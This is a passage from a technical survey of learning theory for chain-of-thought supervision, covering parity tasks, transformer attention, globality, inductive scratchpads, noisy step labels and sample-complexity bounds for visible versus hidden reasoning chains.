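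Theorists had argued for breaking tasks into parts before, but for a different reason. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, asked how much data it takes to check that a self-driving car is safe. An end-to-end system turns camera and radar signals directly into steering and braking. Telling whether such a system fails with probability ε or 2ε requires seeing some failures, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples. If the acceptable failure rate is tiny, no tester can collect that many.

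A system made of separate parts can do better, because some accidents require several things to go wrong together. For example, the camera and the radar may both have to miss a vehicle, and that vehicle must be in the car's path. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that these three events are approximately independent, meaning that the earlier ones raise the probability of the next by at most a small factor *c*. The probabilities then multiply, so if each event has a probability of one in a million and *c* = 1.1, the chance of an accident is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their bound, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would establish this with 95 percent confidence, while checking the system as a whole would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

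The saving depends on the camera and the radar failing almost independently. A power failure that disables both at once would violate this assumption, and millions of ordinary drives might not reveal the danger. Parity steps also lack the redundancy that makes the combined failure rate small. The radar can make up for a failed camera, but a wrong partial parity makes the answer wrong unless a second mistake cancels it, so the error rates in the parity theorem add instead of multiplying.

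The result on driving concerns how much data is needed to validate a system, and does not show whether training would find good parts. Wies and colleagues describe the earlier theory of neural networks as entirely negative. It had shown cases where learning or checking without intermediate supervision is hopeless, but no case where supervision provably makes training succeed.

### From parities to every efficient computation

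The comparison of two bits is the only part of the proof specific to parity. A Boolean circuit, which is a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed size using a polynomial number of gates. Wies and colleagues split gates with many inputs into trees of small ones. Then they list the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, and make each gate's output a labelled step.

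They also have to show that each gate is a simple enough function, so they read the gate's *N* input bits as a binary number. A gate with two inputs has four cases, numbered 0 to 3, and a polynomial of degree three can pass through any four chosen values. For an AND gate, the polynomial equals +1 at 3 and −1 at 0, 1 and 2. The degree and the coefficients do not depend on the length of the input, so the same theorem applies. Given labels for the gates, the network can therefore learn every function computable in polynomial time.

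This positive result needs no cryptographic assumption. Wies and colleagues combine it with the hardness of pseudorandom functions to prove their main theorem. If such functions exist, there are tasks that a network can learn efficiently with step labels and that no efficient method can learn without them.

The idea of teaching a circuit gate by gate is much older than the theorem. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) had a teacher break a concept into subconcepts, one for each gate, and teach one per lesson from labelled random examples. Their learner also runs in polynomial time. Lecture notes by He (2017), *Hierarchical Concept Learning*, give the number of candidates for each gate. A circuit with 32 inputs has at most 8 × 496 + 2 = 3,970 possibilities for its first gate, where 496 is again the number of input pairs. Wies and colleagues add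 that an ordinary network finds the gates by gradient descent, without a specially designed search procedure.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, replaced the network with something even simpler, a separate linear rule for each step that adds up weighted tokens and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. One such rule cannot tell whether two bits differ, but a chain of them can compute whatever a circuit can, because each output becomes a token that later rules can take as input. Malach also trained a small network without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers relate distant tokens, to multiply two four-digit numbers from sequences that spelled out the whole calculation. It got 96.9 percent of 1,000 new products exactly right.

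### What the teacher has to supply

All these theorems assume a teacher who already knows the solution. In a parity task, labeling the first pair requires knowing two of the hidden positions, and a full set of labels requires knowing all of them. The theorems therefore show how to transfer a known procedure into a network, as when people teach arithmetic, but not how to discover an unknown one. They also don't show how to choose small steps that suit a particular learner, which a person who can solve the problem may not know.

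Another drawback is that parity needs *d*/2 − 1 labels for every string. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of labels, regardless of string length, would give a similar advantage. Malach partly answers this by letting each step be the parity of up to *k* tokens instead of two. The chain becomes about *k* times shorter, but the search for each step grows exponentially with *k*. For 32 bits, steps of four tokens reduce the labels from 15 to 5 but raise the number of candidates for the first label from 496 to 35,960. A fixed number of partial parities cannot work for long strings, because at least one of them would have to combine a growing number of tokens.

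Other kinds of steps can be much more efficient. Malach points out that a number of linear rules proportional to log *n* is enough to compute the parity of *n* bits. One way is to write the count of hidden 1s in binary, starting with the leftmost digit. With 16 hidden bits, the first rule tests whether there are 16 ones. The next tests whether at least 8 remain after subtracting any already counted, and the others do the same for 4, 2 and 1. The last digit is the parity. This chain has 5 labels, like the chain of four-token parities, but an efficient learner for linear rules can fit each step without trying subsets. So the number of labels alone does not determine how hard the task is.

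Leaving labels out of an existing chain can greatly increase the data needed for training. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified one-layer transformer trained without labels for one row of the parity tree. Each result in the next row then depends on four earlier tokens instead of two. With *m* tokens in view and *r* of them relevant to a label, the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to *m*⁻ʳ, and the data needed to detect it grow as *m* to the power 2(*r* − 1). Removing one row therefore raises the requirement from *m*² to *m*⁶. At 32 tokens, ignoring constants, it rises from about a thousand examples to about a billion.

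The labels must also be consistent from one example to the next. In the 8-bit task with hidden positions 1, 4, 5 and 7, the string 10110010 has the intermediate results 0 and 1 if the teacher pairs position 1 with 4 and position 5 with 7. Another teacher might pair 1 with 5 and 4 with 7, which gives 1 and 0. Both chains are correct and end in the answer 1, but no single rule for the first label fits both.

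Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, prove that mixing correct chains from different sources can eliminate the advantage of step labels. They study chains that apply one linear rule repeatedly, which a learner can fit efficiently when a single source writes them all. But if two sources each write the chains for their own part of the inputs, then under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can reliably do noticeably better than chance on the final answer, even if every training chain is labeled with its source. The learner can imitate each source well on the inputs that source handled, but it may have no efficient way to tell which imitation to use on a new input.

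Collectors of training data can avoid the problem by keeping only the chains from one source. A small set filtered this way can be enough even when a huge unfiltered mixture is not. Joshi and colleagues also give an efficient method that chooses, as it learns, which inputs to send to which source. The number of chains it requests from each source does not grow as the target error shrinks.

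## How transformers use step labels, and how detailed the steps must be

Current language models are transformers rather than recurrent networks, so they find the two bits behind each partial parity through attention. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, with weights that training adjusts. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, worked out how training sets these weights to compute the same tree of partial parities that Wies and colleagues used. If the strings are long enough and the step labels are correct, the model can learn the tree in a single gradient update.

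### How attention finds the right pair

Kim and Suzuki's model has one layer and predicts each label in two stages. Attention first takes a weighted average of all the earlier tokens, written as +1 and −1. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend only on position. A fixed function φ then turns the average into a prediction, with

φ(−1) = φ(1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1.

Suppose attention puts half its weight on each of the two correct bits. Two equal bits then average +1 or −1, which gives a prediction of +1, and two different bits average 0, which gives a prediction of −1. Both predictions are right, so the model only has to learn which two bits to attend to.

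Training starts with equal weights on all the earlier tokens. For a label *y*, the useful part of the gradient at position *j* is a sum over all earlier positions *i*. Each term is the average over the training examples of

*y* · xᵢ · xⱼ.

If *i* and *j* are the two bits that determine *y*, this product is +1 in every example. For any other pair, the product is a parity of random bits, so it averages close to zero. The two correct positions therefore stand out by an amount proportional to 1/*d*² on strings of *d* bits. Slightly more than *d*² examples are enough to distinguish this difference from sampling noise, and a large learning rate turns it into a large difference in attention. Because teacher forcing gives every step correct inputs, the model can learn all the steps in the same update.

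Kim and Suzuki also prove a lower bound for training on answer-only labels. Earlier theorems averaged the gradient over all possible strings, but this one applies to a finite sample. It covers any differentiable model that processes each example separately and has gradients of moderate size, when training has access only to approximate gradients. If the sample is exponentially large, a model trained with polynomially many gradient computations does almost no better than one that always outputs 0.

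The proven gap is much smaller for samples of realistic size. With *d*¹⁵ examples and the gradient precision that the positive theorem allows, answer-only training needs more than about *d* updates, compared with one under teacher forcing. The bound also assumes worst-case gradient errors rather than ordinary rounding errors. Kim and Suzuki point out that the corresponding theorem by Wies and colleagues needs the same assumption, although Wies and colleagues stated it more broadly.

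### Training on self-generated steps

Kim and Suzuki also study training without teacher forcing. The model generates the whole chain itself, and the loss compares each step with the correct label. Early in training, the untrained lower rows of the tree pass useless results to the rows above, which obscures the learning signal there.

They make two main changes to prevent this. Each result may draw only on earlier rows, so that errors pass through log₂ *k* rows for *k* hidden bits instead of *k* − 1 separate steps. The model also processes extra random strings without labels as a check. An untrained position averages many random bits to nearly 0, so φ gives nearly −1 for any string. If any position in a row gives nearly −1 on all the extra strings, a filter sets the next row's results to zero. The model therefore learns each row only after the previous one works. Each row takes one update,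 so training takes log₂ *k* updates, or 5 for 32 hidden bits.

Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to the self-consistency checks used with language models, but it catches only outputs that hardly vary from string to string. The theorem removes the need for teacher forcing, but the loss still relies on correct step labels.

The experiments used one-layer transformers trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 hidden bits and answer-only labels, the model stalled at chance almost immediately, and adding layers did not help. Teacher forcing solved the task, and so did the filter, with the error dropping in stages as the model learned each row. A model trained on all the step labels but with neither method reduced its average error on the steps. Its final answers still never beat chance, because the last comparison is useless until the model gets every row below it right.

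### One new bit per step

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, used a simpler chain that adds one hidden bit at a time. For the string 10110010 with hidden positions 1, 4, 5 and 7, the running parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the last is the answer. Each label depends on the previous parity, which the model already has, and on one input bit that it must find.

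Fixing the latest result makes the next hidden bit easy to find. If the latest result is 0, the next label equals that bit, and if it is 1, the label is the opposite. The label therefore correlates perfectly with that input bit and not at all with the others. Without the chain, no single bit correlates with the answer when there are two or more hidden bits.

In Wen and colleagues' proof, the layer after attention first picks up a slight correlation with the hidden bit. Attending to that bit then improves the model's predictions, so attention to it grows until almost all the weight is on that one position. Finally, the model learns to combine the bit with the latest result. With *n* bits, of which *k* are hidden and *k* is somewhat smaller than *n*, this takes a constant number of updates and a number of examples roughly proportional to *n*.

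Without the steps, the number of examples must grow exponentially with *k*, even though a one-layer transformer can represent the parity. The proof relies on limited memory, since a network with far fewer than *n* × *k* parameters cannot store enough about past examples to identify the subset. Unlike the theorems on averaged gradients, the proof covers ordinary training on small batches for a constant number of passes. However, *n* × *k* is at most 120 in the 30-bit experiments below, and even a small transformer has many more parameters than that, so the evidence for networks of practical size is experimental.

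Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers on up to 10 million fresh strings. Without steps, the number of examples needed for 30-bit strings grew exponentially as the number of hidden bits rose from one to four. On 100-bit strings with four hidden bits, a transformer with one layer and one attention head still failed after 10 million examples without steps. With steps, it succeeded with 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

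Reusing examples can let transformers learn small tasks without steps. On 20-bit strings with six hidden bits, most of the transformers learned the parity within 1,000 passes over the answers to 10,000 strings, about 1 percent of those possible. A model trained with steps needed five passes. In another trial without steps, a transformer succeeded with 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests this may be because parities that are uncorrelated over all strings are slightly correlated on a small sample, which makes the gradient a little more informative.

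In the successful run, attention gradually concentrated on fewer tokens before accuracy jumped. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2-7B, a general language model, on grade-school word problems. Its attention was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions, and even more so in a version trained further on mathematics. These measurements fit the parity theory but don't show that concentrated attention caused better learning on real text.

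### Longer chains or harder steps

Both chains use very small steps, so they need many labels. Malach's length complexity measures how many tokens are needed. For a given class of targets, such as all parities on *n* bits, and a given type of rule for predicting each token, it is the smallest number of tokens, including the answer, with which rules of that type can compute every target in the class on every input.

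A chain of the linear rules described earlier needs at most as many steps as a circuit of such rules needs gates, so every efficient program has a chain of polynomial length. Malach calls next-token predictors universal learners for this reason. The number of steps does not include the difficulty of learning each rule. The table compares the two for parity on 128 bits with 64 hidden.

| What each step combines | Labels, with the answer | Candidates for the first label |
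|---|---|---|
| The latest result and one new bit | 64 | 128 |
| Any two tokens | 63 | 8,128 |
| Any four tokens | 21 | 10,668,000 |
| Any eight tokens | 9 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| All 64 hidden bits | 1 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ |

The first two rows have almost the same number of labels, but the search is 64 times smaller when the learner knows that every step uses the latest result. Counting the hidden 1s in binary with linear rules, as described earlier, would need only 7 labels and no search over subsets. Whether a chain is good therefore depends on which rules its learner can fit.

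### The globality barrier

The hardness proofs for parity rely on the many possible choices of hidden subset. Transformers also fail to learn some tasks that have a single fixed rule. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure for both cases, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. A parity of *k* hidden bits has globality *k* if the hidden subset contains at most half the input bits, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given any *k* − 1 bits.

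Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the inputs grow. In their main example, the model must determine whether two points in a network are connected. The network's 2*n* points form either one large ring or two rings of *n* points each. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for *n* = 7 or more in 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples. They prove that full gradient descent with limited precision or added noise fails on a variant with three rings, but the general claim remains a conjecture.

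Low globality may not be enough to make a task easy to learn in practice. The parity of all the bits in a string has the lowest possible globality, because the number of 1s determines the parity. Yet *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that the loss landscape for transformers on this task is very steep. The paper also gives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them.

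A scratchpad (space for intermediate tokens) helps only if the training data include labels for what to write in it. Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad without such labels agnostic, and prove that it does not overcome the barrier on the three-ring task, despite the extra memory and computation. An educated scratchpad, which has labels, can overcome the barrier if each label has low globality given the tokens before it. For parity, writing out the running parities reduces the globality to 2. For the ring task, the scratchpad records the path along the links from one point until it reaches the other or returns to the start. This has globality 3, and transformers learn it easily.

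### Reusing one rule at every step

A transformer can learn every step of its training problems and still fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to follow paths of 6 links in networks of 24 points, then tested it on paths of 12 links in networks of the same size. It quickly reached perfect accuracy on the short paths but failed on the long ones because it had overfitted to the number of steps.

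An inductive scratchpad corrected this. The model writes each new state using only the original question and the latest state. Masking hides the earlier states, and renumbering the positions makes every step look alike. The model therefore learns one update rule that it can apply any number of times, and it succeeded on the longer paths.

The same method extended a parity task from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55 in testing, depending on the random seed. On addition, models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers when the input had random spaces between the digits. Another format, which shifts the numbers along at each step and pads the input with random tokens, extended addition from 4 digits to 26. People designed the input formats and update rules for each task, so these gains are not evidence that a model would find a reusable rule by itself.

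Malach's construction allows a different linear rule at every step, whereas a real language model applies the same weights each time. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a single artificial neuron, applied repeatedly to the input and its own output, can carry out any computation that a circuit of such neurons can. Simulating a circuit with *s* gates and *n* inputs takes on the order of *s*² steps and *ns* + *s*² weights, however deep the circuit is. The best earlier construction for a reused rule grew exponentially with depth.

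The neuron's weight on an earlier value depends only on how many steps ago it wrote that value. If four gates produced their outputs at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the links between neighbouring gates would all have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues therefore space the outputs so that no two pairs are the same distance apart, and the neuron writes zeros in between. With outputs at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, the six pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps apart, so each link gets its own weight. A fixed rearrangement of the input prevents similar clashes with the input bits.

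When a learner sees the complete chains, it can efficiently fit a neuron with a yes-or-no output using linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear inequalities at once. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn these neurons in general from final answers alone. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

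Magen and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an ordinary image network on 45,000 labelled images, then recorded all its internal values on 4,000 images. A single neuron trained on those records matched the network's prediction on 99.5 percent of test images and had almost the same accuracy, about 72 percent. The neuron's task was easy only because the network had already learned to classify the images without step labels. The steps also followed that network's layout, and records this detailed are rarely available for human reasoning.

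### Wrong, missing and badly ordered steps

Real step labels contain errors, and the effect of an error depends on where it occurs. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) extends Kim and Suzuki's analysis to training data with flipped labels. Each step above the first row involves three labels, its own and those of its two inputs. Two flips cancel, so an example is misleading at that step only if one or all three labels are wrong. On uniformly random strings, training succeeds in the limit of long strings if fewer than half of the examples are misleading at each step, and fails otherwise.

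With 64 hidden bits, the chain has 63 labels. Flipping just one of them in half the examples ruins training, though it corrupts only 0.8 percent of all step labels. Scattered errors do less harm. If each label were independently wrong 10 percent of the time, only about 24 percent of examples would be misleading for any given step. But in experiments with 128 bits, flipping 40 percent of the labels for each of the first two steps caused a large error, although the theorem allows that much noise. Yin and colleagues explain that the theorem applies only to extremely long strings.

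They also found that inputs that help answer-only learning can harm learning from steps. When many training strings give all the hidden bits the same value, as in the work of Daniely and Malach, a one-layer transformer can learn the parity from answers alone. But in such strings every pair of hidden bits predicts the first label equally well, so the label doesn't show which pair the teacher used. If all the training strings are like this, learning from the steps always fails.

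A mistake made during the computation carries over to later steps. Joshi and colleagues study running parities in which each new result may flip at random. If 1 percent of the steps flip and 64 bits are hidden, the final result is wrong in about 36 percent of the examples. Each label still follows correctly from the previous one 99 percent of the time, so the steps remain informative even when the final answer is unreliable.

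Leaving out intermediate steps makes the remaining ones harder to learn, and filling the gaps with unlabelled placeholder tokens does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues replaced rows of the tree in a 16-bit parity task with such tokens. As they hid more rows, the number of training steps needed for perfect accuracy rose to 314,000. When they trained the placeholders to encode the missing results, the model never needed more than 33,400. Training the placeholders also helped on logic puzzles written as stories, where it raised the share solved by a 4-billion-parameter model from 78 to 95 percent. The model solved all of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. A model may therefore be able to omit most of the written steps at test time if it learned from them in training.

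A teacher can also reveal only part of a chain. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* analyses a chain in which each new bit is the parity of three earlier ones. If the learner has already identified the token that supplies one of the three, it has only two left to find, and the number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the sequence length. Labelling one state often takes less work than labelling a whole chain, so *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) lets the learner choose which intermediate states to have labelled and counts each label equally.

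The order of the tokens also matters. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) cites evidence that transformers can multiply longer numbers than they trained on if they write the product from its last digit to its first. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, while the first may depend on carries from every other column. But reverse order isn't always best. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) compared orders for the digits of final answers on several arithmetic tasks. Average accuracy was 75 percent from left to right, 86 percent in reverse and 95 percent when the model wrote the most informative digits first.

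## How many examples are needed when the chain is shown or hidden

Step labels help with parities mainly by reducing computing time, because a few dozen final answers already contain enough information to identify the subset of input bits. On other problems, step labels can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model for studying the reductions in time and examples separately.

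### One rule applied many times

In this model, as in a real language model, a single rule reads a string of tokens and outputs the next one. The new token goes onto the end of the string, and the rule reads the longer string. After *T* steps, the last token is the answer, and the new tokens before it are the chain of thought.

Suppose the rule outputs 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Starting from the prompt 01 with *T* = 4, it writes 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the final 1 is the answer. A learner with step labels gets the prompt and all four new bits, while a learner with answer-only labels gets the prompt and the final 1. Each learner is also given the class of rules that contains the true one, and has to predict only the last bit for new prompts.

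Malach's model has a separate rule for each of the *T* steps, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *T* even if the learner sees every step. When all the steps share one rule, there is only that rule to learn, so Joshi and colleagues asked whether a learner could learn it from a number of examples that does not depend on *T*.

### When the class of rules is finite

In a finite class of *N* rules, each rule gives one function from prompts to answers, however many steps it takes, so there are at most *N* such functions. The standard bound of (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples therefore holds whether the chain is visible or hidden, and it doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

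Parities over a fixed number of bits form a finite class, so the halving argument used earlier applies. On the 32-bit task with 16 hidden positions, it gives 34 strings if the learner sees only the answers, and 18 if the learner also sees the 15 partial results and tests every pair of tokens for each of them. Showing the partial results therefore reduces an already small number of examples by about half, but it reduces the number of candidates to test far more.

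The finite-class bound also covers computer programs. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has *S* internal states and a tape of symbols. At each step, it reads one symbol and looks up in a table what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. With three possible symbols, the table has 3*S* entries with 6*S* possible values each, so there are (6*S*)³ˢ possible tables. The bound doesn't depend on how many steps the machine runs. For 10 states, 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, it is about 1,300 examples.

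Learning from those examples is easy with the chain and hard without it. Joshi and colleagues have each token record the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and its move. The learner can replay the tape from these tokens, so every step reveals one entry of the machine's transition table. The learner can fill in the entries that never came up however it likes. Without the chain, it has to find a table that gives the right outputs after *T* steps. If the pseudorandom functions described earlier exist, no efficient method can do this for all programs.

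A neural network stored on a computer also belongs to a finite class, because its weights have limited precision. But for a network with a million 16-bit weights, the same formula gives a bound of about 110 million examples. The VC dimension often gives a much smaller bound.

### Counting the strings a rule might read

Let the tokens be bits, and let *d* be the VC dimension of the class of next-token rules. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways in which the class can label *k* inputs, for *k* of at least *d*, to

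(e*k*/*d*)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718.

This grows only polynomially with *k*. Joshi and colleagues bound the number of examples by counting the strings on which a rule's behaviour could matter.

If the chains are shown, *m* examples contain *mT* relevant strings, each consisting of a prompt and the first 0 to *T* − 1 tokens of its correct chain. A rule reproduces all the chains if and only if it gives the right next token for each of these strings. If the chains are hidden, the examples don't show which strings the true rule was applied to. Each prompt has up to 2ᵀ possible continuations, so the answers may depend on the rule's output for up to *m* · 2ᵀ strings.

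A class can label *m* examples in every possible way only if its rules behave in at least 2ᵐ different ways on them. Comparing 2ᵐ with Sauer's limit shows that *m* is at most of order *dT* for hidden chains and *d* log *T* for visible ones. With *d* = 5 and *T* = 1,000, the two limits are 5,057 and 76. Reaching an error of ε then takes at most on the order of *dT* log(1/ε)/ε examples with hidden chains, and *d* log *T* log(1/ε)/ε with visible ones.

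For some classes, a better method of counting would not help when the chain is hidden, even though the count looks wasteful because any one rule follows only one of the 2ᵀ paths from a prompt. Joshi and colleagues prove that for every *d* and *T*, there is a class of VC dimension *d* that requires at least *dT*/2 answers. With fewer, any learner has an error of at least 25 percent in at least 80 percent of samples for some rule in the class. With *d* = 5 and *T* = 1,000, a learner needs at least 2,500 answers, even though the prompts are only 14 bits long.

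### Linear thresholds

The gap in computing time can be large even when the gap in examples is modest. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with linear threshold rules that read the last *d* bits. Each rule adds the weights of the positions that contain a 1 to a constant *b*, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero.

The weights can be any real numbers, but many choices give the same outputs. On *d* bits there are at most about 2 to the power *d*² different rules, ignoring a constant in the exponent. The finite-class bound then shows that a number of examples proportional to *d*² is enough for any *T*, even with hidden chains. With visible chains, the prefix count gives a bound of *d* log *T*, which is smaller unless the chain is extremely long. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether this difference was real or due to their method of proof.

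Each token gives one inequality, so a learner that sees the chains can find the weights by linear programming, as with Magen and colleagues' single neuron. For example, suppose *d* = 3 and the last three bits are 1, 0 and 1. If the next token is 1, then *w*₁ + *w*₃ + *b* must be at least zero, and if it is 0, the sum must be negative. Any weights that satisfy all *mT* inequalities reproduce every chain. For other classes too, a learner that can efficiently fit a next-token rule to labelled strings can also fit one to chains, by cutting each chain into *T* examples.

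With hidden chains, the learner can write an inequality only for the first step, and doesn't know its direction. The second step depends on the first output, which depends on the unknown weights. Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner can reach any fixed error below one half on all these rules, provided that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. This assumption holds if, for example, nobody can efficiently invert the RSA encryption function. The proof converts any such circuit into a single threshold rule applied many times, so an efficient learner for hidden chains could also learn the circuit. Magen and colleagues' hardness result needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist.

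In this model, using the same rule at every step limits the number of examples needed, and showing the chain reduces computing time. If each step had its own threshold rule, learning from visible chains would still be computationally efficient, but the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to *dT*.

### Between constant and linear growth

Hiding the chain can leave the number of examples needed unchanged or multiply it by *T*. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that nearly every rate of growth in between also occurs. Their basic construction gives each rule a secret infinite sequence of bits. The rule outputs the next bit of its sequence if the string so far matches the beginning of the sequence, and 0 otherwise.

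This class has VC dimension 1, because no two strings can receive all four label patterns. If neither string is a prefix of the other, they cannot both match the secret sequence, so they cannot both get the label 1. If one is a prefix of the other and the longer string gets a 1, the secret sequence must match the longer string, which fixes the shorter one's label.

Applying the rule several times makes the answers much more varied. Let *T* = 3, and take the prompts 0, 00 and 000. If the secret sequence starts with 000, the answers are its fourth, fifth and sixth bits. These three bits can take any values, so all eight patterns of answers are possible. In general, *T* such prompts can receive every pattern of answers, and the VC dimension of the functions from prompts to answers is exactly *T*.

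This class is easy to learn when the chain is visible. The prompt 000 produces the fourth, fifth and sixth bits in turn, so one example gives the answers to all three prompts. Let *T* be 1,000, let the prompts be strings of 1 to 1,000 zeros, all equally likely, and let the secret sequence have 1,000 zeros followed by random bits. A learner that sees only answers can do no better than guess on prompts not in its sample, so it needs about 2,300 examples to bring its average error down to 5 percent. With visible chains, nine examples are enough, because the chain for the longest prompt in the sample also contains the answers to all shorter prompts.

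To get slower growth, Hanneke and colleagues restrict where the secret sequence may contain a 1. Suppose 1s may occur only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or at a shifted copy of this pattern. The VC dimension for answers then equals the largest number of allowed positions among any *T* consecutive positions, which is the square root of *T* rounded down. For 10,000 steps, it is 100 instead of 10,000. Other choices of positions can produce, to within a factor of two, any rate that never falls as *T* grows and whose value at *T*₁ + *T*₂ is at most the sum of its values at *T*₁ and *T*₂.

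Hanneke and colleagues prove that no number like the VC dimension, computed from the next-token rules, can both show whether the growth is slower than linear and give a bound on it. If such a number existed, each of its values 1, 2, 3 and so on would come with a bound that grows more slowly than *T*. From these bounds, one can build a new rate that also grows more slowly than *T* but eventually exceeds each of them. Their construction provides a class with this rate, so none of the bounds can hold for it.

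Some conditions guarantee slow growth. The best known is a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure from online learning, where an adversary picks the prompts one at a time and the learner predicts each answer before seeing the correct one. The Littlestone dimension *L* is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case. It is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1. If *L* is finite for the next-token rules, Joshi and colleagues prove that learning from hidden chains takes at most a constant times *L* log *T* examples, for a fixed error and confidence. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) show that some classes need the log *T* factor.

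Doron-Arad and colleagues also study the online game. With visible chains, the learner makes at most *L* mistakes for any *T*. Every wrong chain has a first wrong token, and because the string before it is correct, that token is an ordinary next-token mistake. The learner can make at most *L* of those. With hidden chains, the number of mistakes may grow with the logarithm of *T*, but no faster. For linear thresholds on *d* bits, the best learner makes on the order of *d*² mistakes in both cases, so seeing the chain hardly helps against an adversary.

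All these results assume that the next-token rule is learnable. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class with infinite VC dimension that needs no examples when the number of steps, *T*, is even, but can't be learned from any number of examples when *T* is odd, even with visible chains.

### Removing the length of visible chains

For visible chains, Hanneke and colleagues settled the remaining question by proving that the factor of log *T* is unnecessary. Their proof uses sample compression. The learner cuts the chains into single-token examples and fits several rules, each to the tokens from a few complete chains. It then combines the rules by majority vote so that the result reproduces all the training chains. The final predictor depends on only a small part of the sample, so it is unlikely to have gotten all the other chains right by luck, and it will probably do well on new prompts.

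The number of chains this method needs depends on *d* and on the dual VC dimension *d*\*, which is the VC dimension when rules and inputs swap roles, so that each input labels the rules. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(*d* + 1), but for linear thresholds it is about the same size as *d*. For linear thresholds, Hanneke and colleagues need only a number of chains proportional to *d*, because at most *d* + 1 examples determine the threshold with the widest margin between the 0s and the 1s. This improves on the earlier bound of *d* log *T*.

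Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then found the best possible rate for all classes. For binary tokens, it is

(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to a constant factor. This is also the rate for learning to predict a single token, so no method can improve on it in general. The guarantee is stronger than the original task required, because one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as an error. The chains may also vary in length, as long as they always end. But the learner in Li's proof is impractical. For every new prompt, it has to build a graph of all the chains that the class could produce on that prompt and the training prompts together.

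Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler learner. Bagging is an old method that trains several predictors on random samples of the same data and combines their predictions by vote. Here, the learner repeatedly samples chains with replacement from part of the training set and fits a rule to each sample. To generate a new chain, it takes a vote of the rules on the first token, adds the winner to the prompt, and repeats this for each later token. For chains of *T* tokens and a failure probability of δ, it uses log₂(2*T*/δ) rules, rounded up. At 95 percent confidence, that is 16 rules for chains of 1,000 tokens and 26 for chains of a million.

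A rule that reproduces all the training chains may still make mistakes on new prompts, and a longer chain has more steps where it can go wrong. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Li proved that for some classes and fitting methods a single fitted rule does need the extra factor of log *T*. Voting removes this factor because the rules need not fail at the same step. Suppose three rules fail on the same prompt, one at step 3, one at step 40 and one at step 700. Each would produce a wrong chain alone, but when one makes its mistake, the other two outvote it.

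For each prompt, the proof considers the step where a randomly trained rule is most likely to fail. A rule that reproduces every training chain is correct at that step in each one. Ordinary theory for single tokens therefore limits the average error at the worst step, and the errors at the other steps can't be larger. So on most new prompts, most of the rules are right at each step.

The table compares the bounds for binary tokens. *L* is the Littlestone dimension of the next-token rules, and every bound has a further term of log(1/δ)/ε.

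| Source | Visible chains needed, up to a constant | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | *d* log *T* log(1/ε) / ε | any rule that fits all the chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues | *d d*\* log(*d d*\*) log(1/ε) / ε | a vote that depends on few chains |
| Doron-Arad and colleagues | *L* / ε | an online learner applied to random examples |
| Li | *d* / ε | a new graph for each prompt |
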